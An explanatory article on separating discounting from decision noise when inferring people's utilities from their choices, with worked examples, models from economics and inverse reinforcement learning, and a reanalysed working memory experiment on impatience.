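# Discounting or noise: identifying human utilities from behaviour

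## Utility, discounting, decision noise and what it means to identify them

Reward inference means estimating a person's utilities, the numbers that express how much outcomes matter to them, from their choices. It becomes difficult when people act against their own stated goals. For example, a smoker who wants to quit may get through some days without a cigarette and give in on others. One explanation is that they value their future health highly but give little weight to later outcomes. Another is that they give their future health its full weight but choose erratically, so some of the cigarettes are mistakes. An observer who sees only the smoking can often make either explanation fit, but the two imply different utilities. Under the first, health must be worth a lot for the person to abstain on any day, while under the second a modest value is enough.

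Several fields need accurate estimates of people's utilities. Economists use them to forecast choices nobody has faced yet. In Access Magazine, the economist Daniel McFadden describes how his team surveyed travellers around San Francisco before the BART rail system opened, estimated what they cared about, and predicted that BART would carry 6.3% of work trips. The official forecast was about 15%, and the actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%. But good predictions can rest on mistaken utilities. McFadden says the team was partly right for the wrong reasons, because it had overestimated how far people would walk to a station and how many would take the bus.

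Psychologists want to know how people value delayed rewards because the answer has clinical uses. *Revealing Neurocomputational Mechanisms of Reinforcement Learning and Decision-Making With the hBayesDM Package* (Ahn, Haines and Zhang, 2017) reports that steep discounting is a strong behavioural marker of addiction and that researchers have also linked it to schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. A psychologist who mistakes erratic answers for impatience will misdescribe the patient. AI researchers train systems to pursue what people want, and much of their evidence about those wants comes from human choices.

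### Utility and discounting

An outcome's utility is a number that is higher when the outcome matters more to the person. Machine-learning researchers call this number a reward. When an option's outcomes arrive at different times, the person weights each utility according to its delay and adds up the results to get the option's value.

Under exponential discounting, an outcome t periods away gets the weight γ^t. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the weight that remains after each period of delay, so a lower γ means more impatience. Under hyperbolic discounting, the weight is 1/(1 + kt), where k is the discount rate and a higher k means more impatience. The curves differ in shape. With γ = 0.9 and k = 0.11, both weights are about 90% after one period, but after ten periods the exponential weight is about 35% and the hyperbolic weight about 48%.

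Hyperbolic discounting can make a person reverse a preference just because time has passed. Skalse and Abate (2024) give the example of a gym in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. Buying a membership has a utility of −1, exercising in the next period −16, and enjoying the benefits in the period after that +30. With k = 1, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the time of purchase, compared with 0 for going home, so the person buys the membership. One period later, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person goes home.

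No exponential discounter with these utilities would do that, except by mistake. If γ is above about 0.59, they buy the membership and use it, and if it is lower, they never buy. Exponential discounting is the only form that rules out such reversals, a result that goes back to Strotz in 1955. The gym member is naive, meaning they do not foresee their own change of preference. A sophisticated person would foresee it and not buy the membership. Reversals of the same kind can also come from what economists call present bias, which is extra weight on what happens now, on top of steady discounting.

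### Softmax choice and random responding

Decision noise is the variation in choice that a person's utilities and discounting do not explain. The usual model of it is softmax choice, also called logit choice or Boltzmann rationality. A softmax chooser takes each option with probability proportional to exp(β × its value). With two options, A and B, this becomes

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(V_A − V_B))),

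where V_A and V_B are the values of the options. The parameter β is choice consistency. At 0 the choice is random, and at large values the person almost always takes the better option. Its inverse, λ = 1/β, is the noise scale, the size of the noise in units of utility. (Psychologists tend to call β the inverse temperature, and AI researchers the rationality coefficient.)

Softmax errors become less frequent as the difference in value between the options grows. With β = 1, a person takes the worse option 27% of the time when the values differ by 1, and 0.7% of the time when they differ by 5.

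Random responding produces errors at the same rate whatever is at stake, because the person answers some fraction of questions as if by coin flip. If the fraction is 10%, half of those flips land on the worse option, so the error rate is 5% whether the difference in value is 1 or 5,000. Researchers often combine the two kinds of noise. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes an influential 2017 set-up that assumed people follow softmax choice in 90% of cases and otherwise decide completely at random. An observer who can vary the stakes can tell the two kinds of noise apart, because random responding still produces errors when one option is much better than the other.

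### Inferring utility, discounting and noise together

Reward inference uses these models in reverse, to learn about a person from their choices. People make similar inferences all the time. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) opens with a woman who is walking down the street, stops, turns and runs the other way. She may be acting erratically, or she may have changed her mind or finished an errand nobody noticed. In the paper's experiments, people watched animated figures move through mazes and judged where the figures were heading. A model that inverted softmax planning predicted those judgements well.

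The inversion uses Bayes' rule. For utilities U, discount rate k and choice consistency β,

P(U, k, β | choices) ∝ P(choices | U, k, β) × P(U, k, β).

The first factor on the right is the likelihood, the probability that a person with these utilities, this discount rate and this consistency would have made the observed choices. The second is the prior, how plausible the observer considered that combination before seeing the choices. The observer computes the product for every combination, which gives a joint distribution over all three parameters rather than a separate estimate of each.

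In the gym example, an observer sees someone buy a membership and then go home. The observer considers two descriptions of this behaviour, both with the utilities above.

- An impatient and fairly consistent person, with k = 1 and β = 1. Buying is ahead by 1, so this person buys with probability 73%. Going home is then also ahead by 1, which gives another 73%. The probability of the whole sequence is 53%.
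- A patient and very noisy person, with no discounting and β = 0.05. Buying is ahead by 13, and this person buys with probability 66%. Going home is behind by 14, and they do it anyway with probability 33%. The whole sequence has a probability of 22%.

If the observer initially found the two descriptions equally plausible, the impatient one now has a probability of 71%. If they initially thought the noisy type was three times as common as the impatient type, the impatient description now has a probability of 45%. With so little data, the prior determines which explanation is more probable.

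The two explanations also compete, which statisticians call explaining away. Suppose only two things ever make a colleague late, a cancelled train and oversleeping, and each happens on one morning in ten, independently of the other. Given that she is late, the probability that she overslept is 53%. If we then learn that her train was cancelled, that probability drops back to 10%, because the cancellation accounts for the lateness by itself. The two causes became linked only because we were using both to explain the same fact.

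Discounting and noise are likewise competing explanations for the missed gym session. Learning that this person often makes mistakes even when nothing is delayed gives the observer less reason to infer steep discounting as well, while learning that such mistakes are rare strengthens the case for it. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) found this pattern when they inferred utilities, discounting and noise jointly in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. As they lowered the prior probability of high noise, it became more probable that a simulated person preferred the option chosen less often.

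### What unlimited data can fix

More data would remove some of this uncertainty, but not all of it. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely, and partially identifiable if such data would only narrow it to a set of possible values. Identifiability depends on the kind of data because one kind of choice may determine a quantity that another kind leaves open.

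The simplest failure of identifiability is that β cannot be separated from the scale of the utilities. In the softmax formula, β appears only multiplied by a difference in value, and values are weighted sums of utilities, so doubling every utility and halving β leaves every choice probability unchanged. Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* explains that only the products of the scale parameter and the utility coefficients are identified, so economists commonly set the scale to 1 and estimate the coefficients. It warns that the scale still exists even though it cannot be determined from the data.

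*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) illustrates the same equivalence with numbers. If a person picks the better of two options 90% of the time and their noise scale then doubles, they pick it 75% of the time. The same drop would occur if the difference in quality between the options halved instead, so an observer who sees the 75% cannot tell which happened. Likewise, if one person chooses more consistently than another, the observer cannot tell whether that person cares more or has less decision noise. Ratios of utilities are unaffected because a common scale cancels out. To get β as well, the observer needs some utilities from another source, which the 2023 survey calls a calibration reward function.

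Discounting adds another ambiguity, which remains after the scale is fixed. Suppose the effort of exercising is −16, as before, which sets the unit, and the benefit b, which arrives one period later, is unknown. The observer watches a member for years and finds that they attend on exactly half of the occasions. If β is above 0, the two options must have equal value, so b/(1 + k) = 16. Then b is 16 if the member does not discount at all (k = 0), and 32 if k = 1. If β = 0, the member would attend half the time whatever the value of b. More years of watching would not rule out any of these possibilities. Observing a different choice might, for instance one in which the benefit comes at once, because k would not affect that choice.

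Skalse and Abate prove a more general result about people who discount in any non-exponential way. Even an observer who knows the discount function and the noise model, and has unlimited data on behaviour in one environment, generally can't infer the reward precisely enough to tell which course of action would be best for the person.

### Where "optimal up to random noise" comes from

The softmax formula came to reward inference from two sources. Train (2003), in *Logit*, traces the economists' version to Luce, who derived it in 1959 from assumptions about choice probabilities, and to Marschak, who showed a year later that these assumptions are consistent with utility maximisation. McFadden completed the analysis in 1974. In this tradition, a person's utility has one part that the researcher can model and another that the researcher cannot observe and treats as random. The random part need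 not be a mistake, since a traveller who takes the slower bus may have a reason that the survey missed.

AI research on inferring rewards from sequences of actions, called inverse reinforcement learning, began by assuming optimal behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) showed that a large set of reward functions fits any such behaviour. One of these is a reward of zero for everything, since a person who is indifferent to all outcomes cannot choose wrongly. Real behaviour also poses the opposite problem, because people make errors that no sensible reward would make optimal.

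Adding noise to the model solved that problem, because the person no longer had to be infallible. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made an action exponentially more likely the higher its value, with a parameter for the observer's confidence in the person's ability to choose well. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derived a similar formula in a different way while modelling 100,000 miles of driving by Pittsburgh taxi drivers. They looked for the distribution over routes that matched the features of the drivers' actual routes and otherwise assumed as little as possible. In that distribution, better routes are exponentially more probable. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, later justified the assumption in terms of limited rationality. If all one knows about a person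 is that their choices are, on average, within some margin of the best, then softmax is the model that assumes the least beyond that, and each margin corresponds to one value of β.

The two lines meet in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training language models. People compare pairs of outputs, and developers fit a reward model to the comparisons. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the formula linking the reward model to the comparisons is the economists' binary logit. An economist could attribute the randomness in people's choices to unseen reasons, but researchers in reward inference usually treat it as error.

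Evans and colleagues object that human errors are more systematic than this. Under softmax choice or random responding, a person never takes the worse of two options more than half the time. So if someone smokes every day while wishing to quit, an observer who allows only for noise must conclude that they prefer to smoke. The online textbook *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, which Evans and Stuhlmüller wrote with two colleagues, adds that a large failure in one part of life does not imply erratic behaviour in the rest, whereas a generally low β would.

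Ghosal and colleagues (2022) defend the assumption in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. They found that a noisy-optimal model can approximate many systematic biases well enough to improve the inferred rewards, provided that the observer estimates β instead of assuming a high one. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) report in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that RLHF developers usually set β to a fixed constant, which treats every departure from the reward as uniform noise. They propose lowering β for any comparison that a language model judges likely to reflect a cognitive bias, including hyperbolic discounting. A lower β gives an impatient judgement less weight but does not correct for the direction of the bias.

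## One choice between money now and more money later

Suppose an experimenter repeatedly offers a person $50 now or $100 in 30 days, and the person takes the later sum 30% of the time. For simplicity, we count each dollar as one unit of utility, which also fixes the scale of β. With hyperbolic discounting, the later sum is worth V = 100/(1 + 30k).

The arithmetic is easiest in log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), because under softmax choice the log-odds of taking an option equal β times its lead in value. A share of 30% has log-odds of −0.847, so a combination of k and β fits the data exactly if

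β × (50 − 100/(1 + 30k)) = 0.847.

Every k above 0.033 has one β that reproduces the 30%, so the solutions form a curve. Just above 0.033, the person finds the two sums almost equally good, and β must be very high for such a small difference to produce a 70/30 split. As k grows, the later sum becomes nearly worthless to the person, and β falls towards 0.017. The table shows three points on the curve, with β rounded, and what each predicts if the immediate sum drops to $20.

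| k | β | Value of $100 in 30 days | Takes $100 over $50 now | Takes $100 over $20 now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.186 | $45.45 | 30% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 0.034 | $25.00 | 30% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 0.019 | $6.25 | 30% | 43% |

The first person is mildly impatient and fairly consistent, while the third barely cares about next month and takes the $100 mostly by mistake. They respond identically to the first offer but differently to the second.

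Two offers that differ only in the immediate sum are enough to determine both parameters. The log-odds of taking the later sum are β(V − 50) for the first offer and β(V − 20) for the second, so their difference is 30β. If the person takes the later sum 54% of the time in the second offer, the log-odds rise from −0.847 to 0.160. Then β is 1.007/30, or 0.034, which makes V about $25 and k about 0.1. The method works because k does not affect the value of money received now, so changing the immediate sum shows how strongly the person responds to a known difference in value.

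The observer still needs about 85 repetitions of the second offer before the predictions of 54% and 43% are two standard errors apart.

The observer also has to assume the right kind of noise. Suppose the person takes the later sum 30% of the time in the first offer and 70% in the second. Softmax choice with k = 0.062 and β = 0.056 fits these rates, but so does random responding in which the person answers 60% of the questions by coin flip and has any k between 0.033 and 0.133. A third offer with very unequal values would help tell these two models apart. If the offer is $1 now or $100 in 30 days, the softmax chooser takes the later sum 87% of the time and the random responder takes it 70% of the time.

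### When the utilities are unknown too

People rarely value money in exact proportion to its amount, and many rewards have no price at all. Let the smaller reward have an unknown utility U_S and the larger one an unknown utility U_L. If the smaller reward comes now and the larger one after t days, the log-odds of waiting are

βU_L/(1 + kt) − βU_S.

The observer needs data from at least three delays to find the three unknowns, k, βU_L and βU_S. If the person waits 50% of the time when the delay is 10 days, 30% at 30 days and 20.4% at 90 days, the log-odds of waiting are 0, −0.85 and −1.36.

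1. Subtracting each from the one before removes βU_S and leaves two drops, 0.85 and 0.51.
2. Dividing the first drop by the second removes βU_L. The hyperbolic formula makes this ratio equal to (20/60) × (1 + 90k)/(1 + 10k). Setting it equal to 0.85/0.51 gives k = 0.1.
3. With k = 0.1, the larger reward keeps half its weight after 10 days and a quarter after 30, so the first drop is a quarter of βU_L. That makes βU_L = 3.4 and βU_S = 1.7.

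The larger reward therefore matters twice as much to the person as the smaller one. As before, the observer cannot recover β itself.

However, the result is sensitive to small changes in the percentages. If the last one were 22% instead of 20.4%, the same steps would give k = 0.17 and a utility ratio of 2.7. The result also depends on assuming hyperbolic discounting. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.954 per day and a utility ratio of only 1.6 would produce the same three percentages. Asking the person to choose between the two rewards with no delay would distinguish these cases, since the hyperbolic discounter would take the larger reward 85% of the time and the exponential one 70%.

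If the observer assumes no particular form, three delays are no longer enough, and adding more doesn't help, because each delay adds both an equation and an unknown, the weight at that delay. Halving all three weights in the example (0.5, 0.25 and 0.1) and doubling U_L leaves every choice probability unchanged, so the larger reward could just as well matter four times as much as the smaller one.

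A question with no delay rules out that alternative, because an immediate reward has a weight of 1 by definition, but it does not rule out others. For example, with weights of 0.67, 0.5 and 0.4 and a utility ratio of 1.5, the person would still choose the larger reward 85% of the time when there is no delay, and the other three percentages would also stay the same.

The observer can settle this by delaying both rewards by the same amount. Under softmax choice, this multiplies the log-odds of choosing the larger reward by the discount weight at that delay. If the person takes the larger reward 85% of the time when both come now and 70% when both come in 10 days, the log-odds have halved, so the weight at 10 days is 0.5. The observer can then calculate the utility ratio as before without assuming a shape for the discount function, but must assume that β stays the same when both rewards are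 delayed.

### When more impatience predicts more waiting

Economists call any model that adds noise to the value of each option a random utility model, and softmax choice is the most common example. *Discrete Choice Estimation of Time Preferences* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2014) showed that in these models, when both rewards are delayed, a more impatient person can have a higher chance of choosing the later sum.

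Take a choice between $40 in 10 days and $100 in 40 days, again with money as utility.

| k | Value of $40 in 10 days | Value of $100 in 40 days | Lead of the earlier sum | Chance of the later sum at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20.00 | 20.00 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 13.33 | 11.11 | 2.22 | 10% |
| 0.26 | 11.11 | 8.77 | 2.34 | 9% |
| 0.35 | 8.89 | 6.67 | 2.22 | 10% |
| 2 | 1.90 | 1.23 | 0.67 | 34% |
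| 10 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 46% |

At both k = 0.2 and k = 0.35, the discounted value of the earlier sum exceeds that of the later sum by exactly 20/9, so the two rates give the same choice probability at every β. Even an observer who knew β and had unlimited answers to this question could not tell which of the two rates a person had. Above k = 0.26, greater impatience makes a person more likely to choose the later sum, and the most impatient people choose almost at random.

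This happens because both sums lie in the future. As k rises, both values shrink towards zero, and eventually so does the difference between them. The noise stays the same size, so it determines more of the choices. This also limits how high a rate the observer can estimate. If the observer fixes β at 1 and the person always takes the $40, the best-fitting k is 0.26, even if the person does not care about the future at all.

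The problem disappears if the earlier sum is immediate, as in the $50 offer, because its value then stays the same while the later sum's value shrinks. Apesteguia and Ballester proved that if both sums are delayed, exponential discounting, with or without present bias, always produces a reversal at some discount rate. Hyperbolic discounting produces one when the earlier sum offers more utility per day of delay, as it does here (40/10 against 100/40). If the earlier sum offered less per day, even the most impatient hyperbolic discounter would prefer to wait, and we would learn nothing from the question about the direction of their preference.

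One fix is to add the noise to the logarithm of each value, so that choices depend on the ratio of the values. In the example, the later sum is worth 83% as much as the earlier one at k = 0.2 and 75% at k = 0.35, and the ratio keeps falling as k rises. Apesteguia and Ballester confirmed that this works for single payments, but it can fail when the person receives other income along the way.

How much the reversal matters depends on the questions people are asked. *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2015) gives an example where it would matter. A person chooses between two income streams that both pay $15,000 a year. The first adds $5,000 in year 5, and the second adds $6,000 in year 10. Anyone who discounts by more than about 4% a year should prefer the first stream, but under softmax choice the chance of picking the second starts to rise again once the discount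 rate passes 19% a year, a rate that many people may exceed.

They then reanalysed data from Andersen and colleagues, who had asked 253 Danish adults to choose between 3,000 kroner in one month and a larger sum up to two years after that. For these questions, the reversal would begin at 425% a year or higher, far beyond any plausible rate. So the random utility model's estimate of the yearly discount rate, 27%, was close to the 26% from a model that rules out reversals. If the first payment had been five years away, with the same sums two years apart, the reversal could have begun at 24%.

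The two models' estimates of noise differed much more. Each model allowed for some random responding on top of its main source of variation. The random utility model's estimates imply that people answered about 46% of the questions by coin flip, compared with 13% in the alternative. So the data determined the average discount rate fairly well, but the amount of carelessness an observer would infer depended heavily on the model.

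The estimates of risk aversion themselves differed between the two models. The usual utility functions for risk-averse people also shrink differences in value towards zero as risk aversion grows, and the Danish questions about gambles fell within the affected range. Average risk aversion was 0.66 under the random utility model and 0.75 under the alternative, rising to 1.46 and 1.87 among the most risk-averse fifth of participants.

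### Letting the discount rate vary

The alternative is a random parameter model, which puts the noise in the discount rate, k, instead of in the values of the options. On each occasion the person draws a k from a distribution and then takes whichever option is better at that k, without error.

At k = 0.1, $40 in 10 days and $100 in 40 days are equally good. The person waits whenever the drawn k is below 0.1, so the chance of waiting is the share of the distribution below 0.1. Shifting the whole distribution upwards can reduce this share but never increase it. Apesteguia and Ballester proved that the same holds for any pair of options where people prefer one below some value of the parameter and the other above it.

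Psychologists arrived at a similar model by treating people as uncertain about their own preferences. Su, Garvert and colleagues (2024), in *Older adults are relatively more susceptible to impulsive social influence*, gave 154 young and older adults choices between a small sum today and a larger one up to 90 days later. In one model, each participant had a fixed k and made softmax errors. In another, the logarithm of k followed a normal distribution, whose mean measured the participant's impatience and whose standard deviation measured their uncertainty. The version with an uncertain k and no other noise predicted choices best.

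This does not remove the trade-off between discounting and noise. In the offer of $50 now or $100 in 30 days, the person waits if the k drawn is below 0.033. The observed 30% therefore implies only that 30% of the distribution lies below 0.033. The median k would be 0.038 if the standard deviation were 0.1 on the base-10 logarithmic scale that Su and colleagues use, and 0.11 if it were 1. The $20 offer again distinguishes these two cases, because a person with the smaller standard deviation would nearly always wait, while a person with the larger one would wait 53% of the time.

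Once the observer has data from both offers, different models may give similar estimates of impatience. If the person waits 30% of the time in the first offer and 75% in the second, softmax choice gives k = 0.057, while the model with a varying rate gives a median of 0.061.

The two models' predictions differ more when the stakes are larger. For $500 now or $1,000 in 30 days, the varying-rate model still predicts that the person will wait 30% of the time, because multiplying both sums by ten does not change the k at which the two options are equally good. Softmax choice predicts waiting only about twice in 10,000 choices if utility equals money and β is unchanged. The models' predictions also differ for options that are worse at every discount rate. A random parameter model predicts that nobody will take $40 over $100 on the same day. Since people sometimes make such choices, Apesteguia and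 Ballester add a small chance that the person takes the option they did not want.

The two models also disagree about whether the 30% were mistakes. If k is fixed and the noise is error, the person would have been better off taking the $50 every time, and an adviser who wanted to help would steer them towards it. If k varies, they really did prefer to wait on those occasions. Even the softmax formula does not settle whether the choices were mistakes. Mestieri and Norris (2026), in *Equivalent Logit Choice Probabilities from Optimization and Randomization*, show that the same probabilities arise from people who choose the best option given tastes that vary from one occasion to the next, and from people who pick at random subject to a minimum level of utility. The second group ends up strictly worse off.

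### Whether the reversal is a fault of the model

Several economists have defended random utility models. The debate concerns attitudes to risk, but most of the arguments carry over to delay.

Conte and Hey, in *Rehabilitating the Random Utility Model*, reply that one question could never have identified both a preference parameter and the amount of noise, whether or not the probability reverses. The test is whether a whole set of questions can identify both. The discounting example supports this. An offer of $10 now or $100 in 30 days separates k = 0.2 from k = 0.35 at any β above 0, because a person with k = 0.2 waits more than half the time and a person with k = 0.35 waits less than half.

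Conte and Hey also simulated 1,000 data sets from each model, using the Danish questions about gambles. Fitting the model that had generated the data recovered the true average risk aversion almost exactly, but fitting the other model did not. For example, when the data came from a random parameter model with a true average of 0.752, the random utility model estimated 0.676. The model that had generated the data also fitted better in both cases, so in this setting the data contained evidence about which model was right. Conte and Hey reject the inference that the random utility model's lower estimate for the real Danish participants must be biased, because nobody knows which process produced those participants' choices.

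Another defence is that the reversal may reflect how people really choose. Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, consider two gambles with the same worst outcome, one of which has slightly riskier good outcomes. A moderately risk-averse person clearly prefers the safer gamble. An extremely risk-averse person cares almost only about the worst outcome, so they hardly mind which gamble they get. If weak preferences lead to more erratic choices, this person should choose more erratically, and the question is a poor way to measure their risk aversion. The same could be true of someone with k = 10 choosing between $40 in 10 days and $100 in 40. Both sums are worth less than 50 cents to them today, so they may not give the choice much thought, and their extreme impatience would then look like noise.

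Keffert and Schweizer propose the weaker requirement that the chance of choosing the safer option should rise with risk aversion only where the strength of the preference, measured in money, also rises. They build a random utility model that always meets this condition by adding noise to the amount of money that would make each option as good as the best one. For delayed sums, a comparable step would be to measure the gap in day-10 dollars instead of today's dollars. At k = 0.2, $100 in 40 days is as good as $33.33 in 10 days, which is $6.67 less than the $40. At k = 0.35 the shortfall is $10, and it keeps growing with k, so the reversal disappears.

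Most practical problems arise when an observer assumes that everyone is equally noisy. When Keffert and Schweizer fitted a standard random utility model with one noise level for all the Danish participants, the individual estimates of risk aversion fell in a narrow range. When they allowed each person a different noise level, most of the estimates agreed with those from the other models. Assuming a common β would cause similar problems with delay. A person with k = 0.2 needs a β of about 1 to take the $40 over the $100 nine times out of ten, while a person with k = 10 needs about 15. An observer who assumes β = 1 for everybody cannot describe someone who is both very impatient and consistent.

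Conte and Hey (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *REDRUM*. If a change of scale affects all the questions equally, the noise parameter absorbs it, provided the observer estimates noise and risk aversion together. Distortions can arise when the questions differ in scale and the observer assumes the same noise for all of them. Letting the noise differ between groups of questions restored stable estimates in their simulations, but the observer must then estimate more parameters from the same answers.

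### Discounting and the curvature of utility

Most of the examples so far have treated money as utility. If an extra dollar is worth less to a person as they get richer, a larger later sum is less attractive than it would be if utility were proportional to money. An observer who ignores this will mistake the sum's weaker appeal for impatience.

*Random Discounted Expected Utility* (Apesteguia, Ballester and Gutiérrez-Daza, 2023) gives an example in which two people, each with a baseline wealth of 100, choose between 71.5 now and 80 a year later. The first person discounts exponentially at 9.4% a year and values extra money rapidly less as they get richer. The second discounts at 10.5% and values money in proportion to its amount. Only the first person takes the earlier sum, even though their discount rate is lower.

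Their model lets the discount rate and the curvature of utility both vary from choice to choice, possibly together. It has five parameters: two means, two standard deviations and a correlation. If the two quantities follow a joint normal distribution, five suitable questions identify all the parameters. Two questions about immediate gambles, which discounting does not affect, identify the mean and standard deviation of the curvature. Three questions about delays then identify the rest.

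The model gave an average discount rate of 12.5% a year for 202 of the Danish participants, less than half the 26–27% that the earlier analysis had found by treating money as utility. Two models with additive noise gave similar averages for discounting and curvature, so the type of noise again made little difference at the group level.

For individuals it mattered a great deal, because the additive-noise models gave many people implausible estimates, including extremely large or negative discount rates. Most of these people had made the same choice throughout at least one list of questions. In a typical list, that meant never switching from the safe gamble to the risky one, or from the earlier sum to the later one. Nearly half the sample fell into this group for the gambles, and a similar share did for the delays. Apesteguia and colleagues describe them as having fairly extreme preferences,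 with some noise in their choices.

In one of the two models, estimated risk aversion could not rise much above 1, although about a third of the participants appeared to be more risk-averse than that. The model therefore underestimated the curvature of these people's utility and overestimated how attractive they found the later sums. Their estimated discount rates had to rise to account for how often they still took the earlier sum.

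## The working memory experiment that was read two ways

Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind for a few seconds while using it. People probably need it to compare money today with a larger sum next year, because they have to keep track of two amounts and a delay. Psychologists have therefore tested how people choose when another task takes up part of their working memory. If people then take the immediate money more often, they may have become more impatient or may just be making more mistakes. Two groups of psychologists drew these opposite conclusions from the same data.

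The data came from Hinson, Jameson and Whitney (2003), in *Impulsive Decision Making and Working Memory*. In the first of their four experiments, people chose between $100 to $1,000 immediately and $1,200 to $2,000 after a delay of one week to two years. Everyone did this under three conditions:

- **Digit memory.** Participants saw five random digits, made their choice, and then saw one of the digits again and had to recall which digit had stood to its right.
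- **Random generation.** After making their choice, participants came up with a random digit.
- **Control.** After making their choice, participants pressed the key for a digit on the screen.

Hinson and colleagues estimated a hyperbolic discount rate, k, for each person in each condition. The mean k was 0.646 with digit memory, 0.351 with random generation and 0.301 in the control condition. They concluded that a load on working memory makes people more impulsive. On their account, people under load can't fully take in how large the later reward is, so they overvalue the immediate one. Another of their experiments seemed to support this, because people who scored high on measures of impulsiveness and of problems with executive function also discounted more steeply.

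### The reanalysis

Franco-Watkins, Pashler and Rickard (2006), in *Does working memory load lead to greater impulsivity?*, obtained the raw data from Hinson and analysed each participant separately. They confirmed the mean discount rates but suspected that the load had made some people's answers more random.

The estimation method could not have revealed this, because it had no parameter for noise. For each of many values of k, it found the choices in which the person had taken the option with the lower discounted value, squared the differences in value, and added them up. It kept the k with the smallest total.

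A single careless answer can greatly affect such an estimate. Suppose someone with k = 0.3 per month mistakenly takes $500 now instead of $1,500 in a month. The later sum is worth $1,154 to them, so the mistake adds 654², or about 428,000, to the total. At k = 1, the later sum would be worth only $750, and the same choice would add 62,500. The method can therefore reduce the total by treating the person as more impatient than they are.

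Franco-Watkins and colleagues counted as errors the choices that each person's best-fitting k did not predict. They calculated how much each person's k and number of errors rose from the control condition to the digit memory condition. The two changes were strongly correlated (r = 0.88). Three people had extreme values on both measures, but the correlation was still 0.53 without them. Comparing random generation with the control condition gave a correlation of 0.40.

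### Why coin flips look like impatience

Random responding pulls the share of immediate choices towards 50%. In the control condition, participants took the immediate money only 25% of the time, so any coin flips would make them take it more often. If s is the share without coin flips and r is the fraction of questions that people answer by coin flip, the new share is

(1 − r) × s + r × 0.5.

With digit memory, the share was 30%. Setting s to 0.25 and the result to 0.30 gives r = 0.2, so random responding on a fifth of the questions would explain the whole increase. Each condition had about 60 questions, so someone who takes the immediate money 25% of the time does so on about 15 of them. If they answer 12 questions by coin flip, they take the immediate money on about six of those instead of the usual three, which brings the total to about 18, or 30%.

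The average would also be 30% if one person in five flipped a coin on every question and everyone else chose as before. The data look more like this second case. The three people with extreme values took the immediate money 51% of the time while remembering digits, about as often as if they had flipped a coin.

A few such people can change the mean discount rate a lot. In a group of 40, three people whose k rises by 4 would raise the mean by 0.3 even if nobody else changed. Hinson and colleagues found a difference of 0.345.

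To check the explanation, Franco-Watkins and colleagues took the answers from the control condition and replaced a random 5% of them with coin flips, then 10%, and so on up to 100%. They re-estimated k each time and averaged over 25 simulations. The estimates rose markedly as the share of coin flips grew. At 100%, k was very close to the values for the three extreme participants.

The k that comes out at 100% depends on the questions, not on the person. When every answer is a coin flip, each has an even chance of counting as an error at any k. The total error is then smallest, on average, at the k that brings the two options closest in value across all the questions.

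Franco-Watkins and colleagues also predicted that the bias would reverse in an experiment where people usually preferred the immediate money. The table shows how answering 20% of the questions at random would affect three groups whose preferences stay the same.

| Share of immediate choices without load | Share with 20% random responding | What the load appears to do |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 30% | Makes people more impatient |
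| 50% | 50% | Nothing |
| 70% | 66% | Makes people more patient |

The 50% mark is only approximate for the estimation method used here, which gives more weight to mistakes that involve large differences in value. Equal numbers of mistakes in each direction therefore need not cancel out. When someone with k = 0.3 wrongly takes $1,500 in a year over $500 today, the mistake adds only about 30,000 to the total, a fourteenth of what the opposite mistake added in the earlier example.

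### Whether impatience rose as well

Franco-Watkins and colleagues argued that if the load had only made people more impatient, changes in k would not have been correlated with changes in errors. This claim is too strong, because a change in k can bring the options closer in value, which makes softmax errors more likely even if choice consistency stays the same. For someone with k = 0.1 per month, $1,500 in three months is worth $654 more than $500 now, but at k = 0.5 it is worth only $100 more. Some of the correlation could therefore come from people who did become more impatient.

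This explains the three extreme participants less convincingly. A consistent person could take the immediate money half the time, but mainly when the delay was long or the later sum was small, and a single k would predict most of their choices. These three made many more choices that their best-fitting k did not predict.

Franco-Watkins and colleagues also considered whether the load had increased both impatience and random responding. They rejected this for two reasons. First, if impatience had also risen, k should have gone up even among people who made no more errors than before, and it did not. Second, random responding alone could account for even the largest increases in k. The first reason is stronger, because the second shows only that greater impatience is not needed to explain the data. People who answered many questions at random might also have become more impatient.

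They concluded that the digit task had made a few people answer at random and had little effect on most of the others. They thought it might have been too easy, since participants had to remember only five digits and did not have to rehearse them aloud. The random generation task was easier still, because people produced the digit after they had chosen.

### The reply and the 2010 experiment

Hinson and Whitney replied that the correlation was no longer significant once they removed four outliers. They also reported that the fourth experiment, which used real money, showed no correlation, although mean k again rose slightly under load. They showed that k had increased over the course of the digit task, and took this as a sign that earlier digits were interfering with memory for later ones and that the task was demanding enough.

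In a postscript, Franco-Watkins and colleagues answered that only three of the four people were outliers by the usual standard of 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. These three had also changed in the way that random responding predicts, which is a reason not to discard them. In the fourth experiment, a few people again accounted for the increase in k, but the increase was smaller and the offers had changed. If people in that experiment took the immediate money about half the time, random responding would not have produced a correlation. Fatigue or more frequent guessing could explain the increase over the course of the task just as well as interference could.

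The exchange did not settle how to interpret the fourth experiment. The absence of the correlation is evidence against random responding only if the participants still clearly preferred to wait, and Franco-Watkins and colleagues did not know whether they did.

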